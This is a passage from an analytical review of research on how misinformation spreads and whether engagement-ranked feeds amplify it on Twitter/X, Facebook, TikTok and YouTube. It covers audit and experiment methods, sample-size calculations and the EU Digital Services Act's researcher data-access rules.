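### Cascades on Twitter and pages on Facebook

The best-known result comes from Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018). *The spread of true and false news online* traced how stories that fact-checkers had verified as true or false spread on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. The data contained about 126,000 cascades, each consisting of an original tweet and all its retweets. People were 70% more likely to retweet a false story than a true one. The top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true ones rarely reached more than 1,000. Bots spread both kinds at the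 same rate, so Vosoughi and colleagues attributed the difference to humans. False stories were also more novel, and replies to them expressed more fear, disgust and surprise.

Twitter showed tweets in chronological order until 2016, so engagement ranking can't have affected the results for most of this period. The study is weaker in its choice of stories. In *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (2025), Mohsen Mosleh, Jennifer Allen and David Rand point out that true claims rarely get fact-checked unless somebody finds them important or controversial, so fact-checked true stories don't represent accurate news in general. Vosoughi and colleagues did get similar results from a second set of stories that no fact-checking organisation had examined, which weakens this objection.

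They had also reported that false cascades were deeper and broader than true ones, as though falsehood travelled in a different way. But a large cascade has more room to be deep. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, compared true and false cascades of equal size, and the differences in shape almost disappeared. They concluded that true and false news probably spread by similar mechanisms and differ mainly in "basic infectiousness", the number of further retweets that each tweet tends to set off. (Depth is a shaky measure in any case. Twitter credits every retweet to the original poster, so researchers have to infer who passed a story to whom, and *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) warns that the scope for error grows with the size of the cascade.)

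A modest difference in infectiousness can produce a large difference in cascade size. If each tweet of a true story sets off 0.5 retweets on average, the expected cascade is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2 tweets, counting the original. If that average were 70% higher, at 0.85, the expected cascade would be 1 ÷ (1 − 0.85), or nearly 7 tweets.

Infectiousness is the product of how many people see each tweet and what fraction of them retweet it. The platform strongly influences how many people see a tweet, whereas readers decide whether to retweet it. The reanalysis shows that false stories were more infectious, but it can't show whether this was because more people saw each tweet or because a larger fraction of them retweeted it.

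A study of Facebook pages has the same gap. Laura Edelson and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Engagement with U.S. (Mis)Information News Sources on Facebook*, examined 7.5 million posts by 2,551 American news publishers around the 2020 presidential election. In every political group from far left to far right, the median post from a publisher with a reputation for misinformation drew more engagement than the median post from other publishers. This makes it hard to attribute the result to the tastes of one political side. But the study labeled publishers rather than individual posts, and the researchers had counts of reactions to each post, not of the people who saw it.

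### One user's reliable and unreliable links

Accounts that share unreliable news differ from other accounts in many ways, such as how many followers they have and how well they write. Mosleh and colleagues accounted for this by comparing each user's posts only with that user's other posts. They collected almost 11 million posts that linked to rated news sites from X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn. Most of the posts were from January 2024. They scored the links using Lin and colleagues' combined site ratings, and counted likes and reshares.

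Comparing reliable and unreliable links across all accounts can give the opposite result from comparing them within each account. In an invented example, a small account posts nine links to unreliable sites, which get 10.7 reactions each, and one link to a reliable site, which gets 10. A large account posts one unreliable link, which gets 1,070 reactions, and nine reliable ones, which get 1,000 each. Across both accounts, reliable links average 901 reactions and unreliable ones about 117, mainly because the large account posted most of the reliable links. Within each account, unreliable links get 7% more reactions than reliable ones.

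On all seven platforms, users' links to less reliable sites earned more engagement than their links to more reliable ones. Across the platforms combined, links to the least reliable sites earned roughly 7% more engagement than links to the most reliable. Controlling for a site's political leaning or for paywalls didn't remove the difference. Links did better on platforms that shared their political leaning, but neither conservative nor liberal links had a consistent advantage across platforms.

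Reliable news still received far more engagement in total, because users shared much more of it. The 7% is also due more to low engagement with some reliable outlets than to any special appeal of the unreliable ones. Links to Reuters and four big American newspapers, including the New York Times, drew comparatively few reactions.

Mastodon is the most informative platform for testing the role of ranking because it shows posts newest first. The association between unreliable sites and higher engagement was particularly strong there, so engagement ranking is unlikely to be the sole cause. An exploratory check of the messaging app Telegram gave similar results. Readers seem to react more to what unreliable sites publish even when no algorithm favours it, perhaps because it is more novel, negative or moralising.

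That finding doesn't rule out a further effect of ranking elsewhere. A feed that ranks posts by predicted reactions could turn a small preference into a large difference in exposure. X was the only platform where the researchers could count views, and users' less reliable links did get more views there. But this association was only a fifth as strong, in standard deviations, as the association between unreliability and engagement, so the preference evidently didn't carry over fully into views. Mosleh and his co-authors suggest that X may have limited the reach of such posts because some groups of users don't react to them, or that the followers who retweet unreliable news may have few followers of their own.

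The comparison also can't hold everything constant. A user may write a livelier caption for a sensational story than for a dull one, or share unreliable sites mainly on subjects that people like to argue about. Users who share only one kind of source have almost no influence on the result, and they may include the people most committed to spreading misinformation. The ratings also cover whole sites rather than individual articles. If many of a poor site's articles are accurate, a 7% engagement advantage for the site could hide a larger one for its false articles. This may partly explain why the 7% is so much smaller than the 70% for fact-checked stories.

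### Two measurements in Europe

SIMODS, the monitoring project led by Science Feedback, adds the big platforms missing from that study. It covers Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok, along with X and LinkedIn, in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* reports the project's first measurement, from March and April 2025. *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe*, published in March 2026, covers October 2025.

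A random sample of public posts from each platform would have been ideal, but only LinkedIn supplied one on request. For the other platforms, the team searched for about 100 keywords per language on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. The second search produced about 3.3 million posts with 18 billion views. A language model filtered out irrelevant material, and the team then drew about 500 posts per platform and country. Each post's chance of selection was proportional to its views, so a video with 1 million views was 100 times as likely to enter the sample as one with 10,000. Because of this weighting, the share of false posts in the sample estimates the share of views that go to false posts.

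Professional fact-checkers then labelled the sample. A second fact-checker independently labelled a fifth of it, and the two agreed in 85% of cases. The table gives the prevalence of misinformation, with 95% confidence intervals that allow for sample size and disagreement between fact-checkers.

| Platform | March–April 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 20.2% (17.7–22.6) | 25.0% (22.6–27.5) |
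| Facebook | 13.4% (11.5–15.4) | 14.9% (13.2–16.8) |
| YouTube | 8.5% (6.9–10.2) | 12.3% (10.6–13.9) |
| X | 10.6% (9.0–12.2) | 10.6% (9.0–12.2) |
| Instagram | 8.0% (6.4–9.4) | 7.7% (6.5–9.2) |
| LinkedIn | 2.3% (1.3–3.2) | 1.0% (0.5–1.5) |

In the top row, a quarter of TikTok posts are false only among those on the chosen topics that fact-checkers labelled false, credible or unverifiable, not among everything people watch. In *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*, Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026) recalculated the first measurement using every labelled post as the denominator, including irrelevant ones that the filter had missed. This lowered TikTok's figure from 20.1% to 11.2%. Even the lower figure excludes posts that the keyword search never found, such as dancing and cookery videos.

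The choice of keywords probably inflates the figures. Half were neutral, such as "Zelensky". The rest were terms that often or mostly appear in misleading posts, such as "vaccine side effects" and "climate scam", and the fact-checkers dropped any of these whose first 20 search results contained no viral misinformation. This rule helps to find falsehoods, but it makes the sample a poor basis for estimating how common they are. Weighting by views doesn't correct this, because posts that match no keyword can't be selected.

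Amarasinghe and colleagues tested how much the results depend on particular keywords. They redrew the keyword list at random many times, so that some terms dropped out and others counted more than once, and recalculated prevalence each time. TikTok's interval for the first measurement widened from 17.9–22.6% to 12.6–25.5%, and X's from 7.3–10.4% to 5.9–14.0%. The test only resamples terms already on the list, so it doesn't show what the prevalence estimates would have been without the viral-misinformation rule. Comparisons over time are more reliable, because both measurements used the same keyword framework and much of the bias should cancel out.

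The averages also combine countries with very different rates. In the first measurement, TikTok's prevalence was 43% in France but about 8% in Poland and Spain. TikTok still had the highest prevalence and LinkedIn the lowest under every method Amarasinghe and colleagues tried, so that ordering is probably the most reliable finding from the prevalence figures.

### The misinformation premium

SIMODS measures engagement separately, by account. The team took the 50 most-viewed accounts for each platform and language, added accounts the fact-checkers already knew, and left out politicians. An account counted as low-credibility if it had shared at least two false or misleading posts, and as high-credibility if at least 95% of its posts were trustworthy. For each group, the researchers calculated the average number of likes, comments and shares per post per 1,000 followers. The misinformation premium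 is the low-credibility figure divided by the high-credibility one.

Science Feedback puts the premium in the second measurement at about 11 on YouTube, 10 on X, 9 on Facebook, 4 on Instagram and 2 on TikTok, with no significant difference on LinkedIn. (Its published averages actually imply nearer 8 for Facebook and 3 for Instagram.)

An account needs only two false posts to count as low-credibility, so one that posts 20 times a day could qualify with two errors among about 600 posts in a month. The premium covers all of an account's posts, true and false, so it doesn't show that the false ones did better.

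The comparison group matters just as much. High-credibility accounts are mostly news organisations and scientific institutions, which draw few reactions for their size. SIMODS also has a "neither" group, largely accounts that share opinions. On X, this group earned 18.1 interactions per post per 1,000 followers, compared with 11.9 for low-credibility accounts and 1.3 for high-credibility ones. It also came first on TikTok, Instagram and LinkedIn. On these four platforms, the premium seems to reflect low engagement with posts that sound like a news agency more than high engagement with falsehood, which fits the big newspapers' weak results in the seven-platform study. On Facebook and YouTube, however, low-credibility accounts earned about three times as many interactions as the "neither" group by the same measure.

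Size is a further complication. Low-credibility accounts are smaller, with an average of 115,000 followers on X against about 1 million for high-credibility ones, and small accounts of every kind tend to earn more reactions per follower. On YouTube, high-credibility channels in the smallest size band earned 4.6 interactions per 1,000 followers, and those in the largest band 0.24. Science Feedback therefore divided the low-credibility accounts into four equal groups by number of followers and compared each with high-credibility accounts in the same range. Dividing its published averages gives these premiums:

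| Platform | All accounts | Smallest | Second | Third | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 11 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| X | 10 | 2.8 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 28 |
| Facebook | 9 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| Instagram | 4 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| TikTok | 2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

Science Feedback takes this as confirmation, and on most platforms the premium does persist in every band. But YouTube's is well below 11 in all four bands, so channel size accounts for a good part of the headline figure. TikTok's premium disappears in three of the four. In the first measurement, it appeared only in the third band, and high-credibility accounts did better in the largest. On LinkedIn, high-credibility accounts earned more than twice as much engagement as low-credibility ones in both of the platform's two bands.

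Matching accounts by size doesn't correct for bias in how they were selected. A small account can reach the top 50 by views only if its posts get unusually many views for its number of followers. Since low-credibility accounts tend to be small, selecting by views favours the ones with high reach per follower. The fact-checkers' own list gave broadly consistent results, which is somewhat reassuring, but fact-checkers also tend to notice accounts whose posts spread.

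The premium on X rose from about 4 to about 10 between the two measurements, mainly because high-credibility accounts' engagement rate halved, from 2.6 to 1.26. The low-credibility rate rose by only a fifth, from 9.9 to 11.9. The set of accounts had also partly changed, and the team couldn't go back far enough through X's interface, so the X posts for the top-50 accounts came from January 2026 instead of October 2025. Some of the rise may be real, but it would be rash to conclude that X now rewards misinformers two and a half times as much as before.

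The tenfold premium in SIMODS is much larger than the 7% in the seven-platform study by Mosleh and colleagues, but the two studies make different comparisons. SIMODS compares different accounts, with different audiences and styles, whereas Mosleh and colleagues compare posts by the same account that link to more and less reliable sources. The countries and dates also differ, so one figure can't meaningfully be subtracted from the other. Still, the gap suggests that most of the premium comes from the kind of account and its followers, and rather little from the reliability of a particular link.

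### Reach and response

Science Feedback describes the premium as an indicator of algorithmic amplification. Whether it is depends on how the extra engagement arises, and a simple identity separates the possibilities:

interactions per follower = views per follower × interactions per view

Views per follower measure reach, which ranking can change directly. Interactions per view measure response, meaning how readily people react to a post once they see it. Suppose three invented accounts have 10,000 followers each:

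| Account | Views per post | Interactions per view | Interactions per post | Per 1,000 followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible newspaper | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 2 |
| Rumour account A | 10,000 | 2% | 200 | 20 |
| Rumour account B | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 20 |

Both rumour accounts have a premium of 10. Account A's comes entirely from reach, because its posts get ten times as many views as the newspaper's but its viewers engage no more often. Account B's comes entirely from response, because its posts get no more views than the newspaper's but its viewers engage ten times as often.

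SIMODS obtained view counts for YouTube, X and TikTok. In the second measurement, low-credibility accounts got about five times as many views per follower as high-credibility ones on YouTube and X, and about twice as many on TikTok. Dividing the premiums by these figures gives the part due to response:

| Platform | Premium | Reach | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 11 | 5 | 2.2 |
| X | 10 | 5 | 2 |
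| TikTok | 2 | 2 | 1 |

By this calculation, reach accounts for more of the premium than response does on all three platforms, and for all of it on TikTok. The first measurement found smaller reach ratios, of about 3 on YouTube and 2 on X and TikTok, so the split between reach and response isn't stable. The researchers also didn't match accounts by size when they counted views, so the reach figures presumably contain some of the same distortion as the premium.

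Amplification by a ranked feed would produce greater reach per follower, but other factors could too. Followers may reshare the posts to people who don't follow the account. A newspaper that has been on X for 15 years may have many followers who no longer open the app, and one that publishes 50 posts a day, far more than any follower will scroll through, may get fewer views on each. Separating these factors from the effect of ranking requires a comparison with a baseline feed, which SIMODS doesn't have.

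An engagement-ranked feed scores a post by the predicted reactions of people who see it, so interactions per view are much closer to what the score measures than interactions per follower are. A ratio of 2 on X and YouTube would give low-credibility accounts an advantage in such a feed, and a ratio of 1 on TikTok would give them none. This comparison is approximate because SIMODS weights likes, comments and shares equally, and ranking scores usually don't. The ratio also reflects only the people who saw the posts. If a feed already shows rumours mainly to users who enjoy them, the response rate will be higher than it would be among users in general.

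None of these ratios measures how many views low-credibility posts get in total. Suppose a newspaper on X has 1 million followers and a rumour account has 100,000. The newspaper's posts get 0.1 views per follower and 2% of those views lead to an interaction, so each post gets 100,000 views and 2,000 interactions. The rumour account's posts get 0.5 views per follower and 4% of those views lead to an interaction, so each post gets 50,000 views and also 2,000 interactions. Per follower, the rumour account gets ten times the engagement, because it has five times the views and twice the interactions per view, yet its posts get half as many views. Science Feedback's averages for X are close to these invented figures. Low-credibility accounts there had about a ninth as many followers as high-credibility ones but got about five times the views per follower, which implies very roughly half as many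 views per post.

High-credibility accounts lead in views because they have more followers, and on X that follower gap is narrowing. Between the two SIMODS measurements, follower counts on X grew by about 1.4% a month for low-credibility accounts and about 0.4% for high-credibility accounts. If both rates stayed the same, low-credibility accounts, which averaged 115,000 followers, would take about 18 years to catch up with high-credibility accounts, which averaged 1 million.

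## How can outsiders measure amplification without seeing the ranking system?

Measuring amplification requires a baseline feed, which SIMODS didn't have. A platform can create one by switching ranking off for some users. Researchers outside the company have to build one from artificial accounts, volunteers' browsers or public statistics, and these methods don't all estimate the same quantity.

### Artificial accounts

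In a sock-puppet audit, researchers open accounts for people who don't exist, have software operate them according to a script, and record what the platform shows them. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, ran such an audit for 27 weeks. (*Nature* published the final version in 2026 as *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*.)

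Each week, the researchers set up 21 new accounts on phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. For training, nine accounts watched up to 400 videos each from Democratic channels and nine watched the same number from Republican channels, while three skipped this step. All 21 then spent six days on TikTok's main feed, pausing for an hour after every ten videos to avoid looking automated. The accounts watched each training video for one minute and each recommended video for ten seconds, according to Dolan (2026) in *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds*. Of 567 runs, 323 were usable. The others failed mostly because phones lost their connection or TikTok detected the bot.

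Three language models classified the videos' transcripts by party. Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more from the opposing side.

These figures measure partisan skew, not accuracy. The only check on accuracy was a secondary analysis that compared the transcripts with 20,950 false headlines from the fact-checkers Snopes and PolitiFact. Fewer than 1% of videos of any political leaning closely matched a headline. This is a poor estimate of how common false videos were, because fewer than a quarter of the videos had transcripts, and a false video could match only if a fact-checker had already checked a similar claim. A video debunking a headline could also match it.

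The audit compares two kinds of user on the same ranked feed. Accounts that only watch videos follow nobody, so they have no chronological feed to use as a baseline. Ibrahim and colleagues instead built 48 models of what the accounts would have seen if TikTok had picked videos in proportion to likes, shares, follower counts and other public metrics. The observed skew towards Republican videos was larger than any of the models predicted, and most of the engagement measures predicted a Democratic skew. Publicly measurable popularity therefore doesn't explain the result. TikTok's private predictions of what each user will watch might still explain it, although Ibrahim and colleagues argue that such a hidden factor would have to be implausibly strong.

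To measure the amplification ratio, an auditor needs accounts that can view both a ranked feed and a newest-first feed. On X, the auditor can give each artificial account a list of people to follow and then open the two feeds in turn, as Morosini and colleagues did with their 1,120 accounts. The resulting ratio is specific to those lists and the scripts that run the accounts. If each list includes one rumour account but real users typically follow none, or five, their ratio could be quite different.

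Artificial accounts also behave unlike people. The TikTok bots watched every recommended video for ten seconds, so after the first day their viewing provided almost no new information about their preferences. The share of political videos jumped after training and then declined, though it stayed above the level of the untrained accounts. The measured skew may therefore depend on how long the bots keep scrolling. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the team's account of the project, acknowledges that the bots capture only the earliest stage of a user's time on the platform.

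*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) reports the common objection that bot audits cannot attribute a pattern in a feed to the algorithm without controlling for users' behaviour, because the feed reflects what it has learned from users. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) notes that existing audits rely on simplified users and mostly cover a few platforms, Western countries and English.

Some auditors check that the training worked. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) trained 25 accounts, inspected about 60 recommended videos for each, retrained those whose feeds didn't lean the intended way, and dropped any that still failed. Dropping accounts is reasonable in a study of comments, but in a study of the feed itself it would exaggerate the effect of personalisation by removing the accounts whose feeds had responded least.

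### Replaying a real person's history

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) uses real viewing histories instead of invented scripts. The histories come from Nielsen, a research company that recorded the desktop browsing of a panel of 87,988 Americans.

For each of 125 real people's viewing histories, four bots first watched the same 60 videos in the same order, so YouTube had the same evidence about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the person's history. The other three followed only recommendations. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage. The researchers scored each channel's political leaning, so this study didn't measure truth either.

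The bots that followed recommendations ended up watching less partisan content than the bot that copied the person. The gap was widest for people who watched the most far-right content. An ordinary sock puppet would have shown only that YouTube recommends right-wing videos to right-wing viewers. Replaying these viewers' histories also showed that they chose videos further to the right than the ones YouTube recommended.

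Hosseinmardi and colleagues call the gap the user's preference. That is a little generous to YouTube, because the people in the panel had been using the site with its recommendations switched on. They compare viewing that follows only recommendations with a person's real mixture of searches, subscriptions and recommended videos. This comparison can't show what the person would have watched if YouTube had never recommended anything. If YouTube recommended a far-right channel to someone in 2018 and they subscribed, their later visits count as preference.

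The replay was also imperfect. The bots watched each video for half as long as the person had, up to ten minutes, and compressed months of viewing into two or three days. They ran in early 2023 on histories that began in October 2021, so some of the news they watched was over a year old.

### Two feeds from the same person

A browser extension can collect feeds from real users. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 806 American Twitter users installed one in February 2023. It collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked timeline, covering the page so that the person couldn't see the tweets. At the same time, the researchers requested the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, without being told which timeline each came from.

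Both lists belong to the same person at the same moment, so differences between users don't affect the comparison. Differences in scrolling don't affect it either, because nobody has scrolled through either list. The design comes close to meeting the condition that Stray and colleagues set, which is to compare two algorithms while holding user behaviour constant.

The design covers only ten tweets, a small part of what most people read, and a ratio for the top ten may not hold further down the feed. Only the ranked ten could include tweets from accounts the user didn't follow, so the basic comparison combines the effect of adding those tweets with the effect of reordering. The design also doesn't remove the influence of past ranking on whom people follow.

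Another difficulty raised in the study is that users may want the emotional tweets that a ranked feed favours from the accounts they follow. That matters for deciding whether ranking exploits people's impulses, but much less for accuracy.

In data donation, a related method, users download their own records from a platform and give them to researchers. A donated viewing history can cover months and include viewing on phones, which browser extensions usually miss. But it lists only what the person saw, so researchers still need a baseline from another source.

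Both methods rely on volunteers. The Twitter participants came from a website for paid online tasks, used Chrome and followed at least 50 accounts. People who see a lot of misinformation may be the least likely to take part. Suppose 95% of users get 1% of their views from low-credibility sources in either feed, while the other 5% get 41% in the ranked feed and 21% in the chronological one. If everyone reads the same number of posts, prevalence is 3% in the ranked feed and 2% in the chronological one, a ratio of 1.5. A study that recruited only from the 95% would find 1% in both feeds, and therefore no amplification.

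Weighting volunteers by age, sex and party wouldn't fix this unless those traits predicted who belonged to the 5%. Hosseinmardi and colleagues could oversample heavy far-right viewers, who made up about 1% of their histories, because the Nielsen panel had already recorded them.

### Views above expectation

Where a platform publishes view counts, researchers can compare a post's actual views with the number they would expect it to get. They estimate the expected number from posts by reliable accounts, using factors that predict views, such as followers, topic and time of day. A low-credibility post with 3,000 views and an expected 2,000 has a ratio of 1.5. The baseline for this ratio comes from other accounts on the same ranked platform, so it isn't the amplification ratio.

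Including a post's reactions among the predictors, to see whether the platform gives it more views than its engagement warrants, can produce badly misleading results. The table shows the same three invented accounts, each with 10,000 followers, and uses the newspaper as the standard. The newspaper gets 20 reactions from 1,000 views, or one for every 50 views.

| Account | Actual views | Reactions | Expected from followers | Ratio | Expected from reactions | Ratio |
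|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 1,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Rumour account A | 10,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Rumour account B | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.1 |

Account A has ten times the newspaper's reach, but the excess disappears after adjusting for reactions, because A got its extra reactions from its extra views. Account B has the same reach as the newspaper, but after the same adjustment it looks as though the platform has cut its views by 90%. A feed that ranked purely by reactions would probably show B more widely, so the platform may have demoted B, but it is equally possible that B's few viewers are devoted fans and that nobody else would react.

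Predictors that exist before the post appears, such as the account's follower count and its usual rate of reactions per view, avoid the circularity. The TikTok models have the same weakness, since a video's likes partly reflect how often TikTok has recommended it, but the error probably biases the result against the study's conclusion. If TikTok had favoured Republican videos, they would have collected more likes, and part of the skew would have appeared in the models as an effect of popularity.

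Even with good predictors, outsiders can't tell from a public view total which views came from ranking and which came from reshares, searches or links on other websites.

### Random assignment

A platform can randomly assign users to a ranked or a chronological feed. Twitter did this when it kept 1% of its users on a chronological timeline, and Meta did it with academics on Facebook and Instagram. These experiments are large and cover phone use. But companies invite few researchers to take part, and a company's involvement raises doubts about the research's independence.

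Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, ran an experiment on X without the platform's help. In late 2023, 243 users installed a Chrome extension that recorded every tweet loaded on their screens, over 800,000 in total. For the first week, the extension left their timelines unchanged. For the second, it locked each person into either the ranked or the chronological timeline, chosen at random, and for the third it switched them to the other.

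A paired-feed study compares two lists before anyone reads them, while an experiment also measures how people respond to the feed they get. In the running example, an experiment can measure both the ratio of shares, 1.5, and the 2.5-fold rise in total exposure. A paired-feed study can't measure the rise in exposure because it doesn't observe how long people scroll.

Because everyone switches timelines in the third week, each participant can be compared with themselves. Half of them started with each timeline, so a burst of false stories in one week affects both timelines about equally. Carry-over remains a problem, because someone who follows a rumour account they found in the ranked week will still see its posts after switching to the chronological timeline. A week is also short, because users and posters can take months to adjust to a new feed. The extension could not control what participants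 saw in X's phone app.

Neither kind of experiment shows what would happen if a platform stopped ranking everyone's feeds. The participants' feeds change while nearly everyone else's stay ranked, so a participant with a chronological feed still sees posts that people wrote and reshared on a platform that rewards engagement.

### Re-ranking in the browser

An extension can also rearrange a feed before the user sees it. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide to such experiments, explains that participants only have to install the extension and grant it permission to alter the page. The extension reads the posts that the platform has sent, scores them by a rule the researchers choose, and moves, hides or edits them. Researchers can assign the rules at random and test a new ranking without asking the platform to build it.

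This method can isolate the effect of order. Suppose X sends 200 posts, four of them from low-credibility sources, and the user reads the first 100. X's order places three of the four in the first 100, a share of 3%. If the extension sorts the same 200 posts by time and only two fall in the first 100, the share is 2%. The ratio between the two shares, 1.5, is due entirely to order because both are drawn from the same 200 posts.

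The extension can't recover a post that the platform never sent. If X had already favoured low-credibility sources when choosing the 200 posts from its much larger pool, both versions would contain that bias and the ratio would not reflect it. Re-ranking is therefore better suited to testing remedies than to measuring a platform's total amplification. X's published code gives some help in examining that earlier selection.

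### How many views and how many users

Whichever method supplies the two feeds, somebody has to label enough views to distinguish them. Researchers usually ask for 80% power, meaning that a study would detect a real difference four times out of five. With the usual 5% significance threshold, the number of labelled views needed in each feed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

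where p₁ and p₂ are the two prevalences. For 3% and 2%, this gives 7.84 × (0.0291 + 0.0196) ÷ 0.0001, or about 3,800. A sample of 500 views per feed, the number of posts SIMODS labels for each platform in each country, would detect the difference only about one time in six.

The formula assumes perfect labels. With the imperfect labeller described earlier, the measured shares are 4.34% and 3.56%, which are closer together and noisier, so the required sample rises to about 9,800 views per feed. But combining machine labels with about 2,000 expert labels from a carefully chosen sample can give roughly the precision of 3,800 ordinary labels.

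The formula also assumes that views are independent, but views from the same person aren't. Someone who follows three rumour accounts, for example, will see their posts repeatedly. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of views per user and ρ measures how similar one user's views are, from 0 (no more alike than different users' views) to 1 (identical). The table assumes ρ = 0.05.

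| Views per user | Multiplier | Views needed per feed | Users needed per feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3,800 | 3,800 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 5,500 | 550 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 22,700 | 230 |
| 1,000 | 50.95 | 195,000 | 195 |

Going from 100 views per user to 1,000 takes more than eight times as much labelling and reduces the number of users needed by only 35 per feed. With this ρ, adding more views per user would never bring the number of users much below 190. The same applies to bots. Accounts in the TikTok audit watched an average of about 880 recommended videos each, so the audit's precision depends far more on the number of accounts than on the total of 284,000 videos.

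A study needs fewer users if each one supplies both feeds. At ten views per feed, separate groups would need about 1,100 users in total. If users' underlying shares of misinformation in the two feeds have a correlation of 0.8, about 400 users who each supply both feeds would be enough. The Twitter study's 806 participants would be more than enough, but only if misinformation were spread among users about as evenly as a ρ of 0.05 implies. If a small minority sees most of it, ρ is higher and the study needs more users.

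### Platforms that change during a study

YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019 and said this had cut watch time for borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50–70%. Hosseinmardi and colleagues limit their conclusions to the period since then because outsiders cannot recreate the older system to test it. Audits from 2018 and 2023 can disagree and both be right, since they tested different systems.

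Changes to a platform can also end a study early. Ibrahim and colleagues planned to continue until after the presidential inauguration in January 2025, but TikTok stepped up its bot detection after November 11, 2024, which forced them to stop. Two of their Republican training channels had also disappeared during the study. More changes may be coming, since the European Commission told TikTok in November 2026 to alter its main feed, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

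The best protection against changes over time is to collect both feeds simultaneously. Suppose an auditor records the chronological feed in September, when 2% of views in either feed go to low-credibility sources, and the ranked feed in October, when an election has raised this to 3%. The ratio of the ranked share to the chronological share will be 1.5 even if ranking has no effect. Simultaneous collection removes that error, but the result still describes only the version of the feed that was running at the time.

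### What the law obliges platforms to provide

Access to the platforms' own records would reduce many of these difficulties. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to give researchers data. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) reports that the European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list of very large services in August. Very large services must also offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling the user. This gives auditors in Europe another possible baseline, although such a feed may still rank posts by general popularity.

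Paragraph 12 of the article covers data that is already public, which eligible researchers can request directly from a platform. On 19 December 2024, and again on 7 October 2025, the SIMODS team asked all six of its platforms for a random sample of 200,000 posts per language. Only LinkedIn supplied one. TikTok and YouTube let the team run its own searches through their programming interfaces, and for Facebook, Instagram and X the team had to use the sites' search functions and outside tools. Science Feedback says there was no technical justification for the obstacles. Because of the refusals, the team had to rely on keyword searches, which are the main reason to doubt the SIMODS prevalence figures.

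Even the full samples would not have been enough to measure amplification. A random set of public posts with view counts can show prevalence, but calculating the amplification ratio requires separate view counts for the ranked and chronological feeds, which platforms don't publish. SIMODS obtained no non-public data, so it also lacked the records its researchers wanted on payments to accounts.

Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act allows vetted researchers to request non-public data. Since October 2025, they have applied through a European Commission portal. A national regulator checks their independence, funding and data security, then sends the request to the platform, which has 15 days to ask for changes, for example to protect trade secrets. A request for view counts by feed, source and date would suit this route well if the researchers can tie it to a systemic risk in the EU,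 such as harm to elections or public health. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a summary of a conference talk by Katrin Weller, describes the Article 40 duty as helpful but "not a perfect solution".

Enforcement has been slow. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included denying researchers access to public data. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission approved an action plan from X in July 2026. X is contesting the fine in court, and the US government is joining the challenge, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

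The Commission also preliminarily found in October 2025 that Meta and TikTok had made access to public data too burdensome. Meta agreed to binding commitments in a DSA case at the end of November 2026, but The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) describes these as covering the reporting of illegal content and users' complaints, which won't help anyone obtain a sample of posts. If the Commission makes a final finding of breach, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. According to Peers, EU case law hasn't yet settled whether private parties can enforce the DSA themselves, so a researcher who is refused data by a platform may have to wait for a regulator to act.

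## What have audits and experiments found about unreliable content?

Few studies have both a baseline feed and reliability labels, and their results are mixed. On Twitter in late 2022, ranked feeds contained a much smaller share of links to low-credibility sites than chronological feeds did, but they showed election rumours to some accounts twice as often. On Facebook in late 2020, the share of content from untrustworthy sources was about 40% smaller in the ranked feed than in the chronological feed. Most of these differences have identifiable causes, such as how a platform treats links and the misinformation filters it runs alongside its ranking.

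### Links to unreliable sites on Twitter

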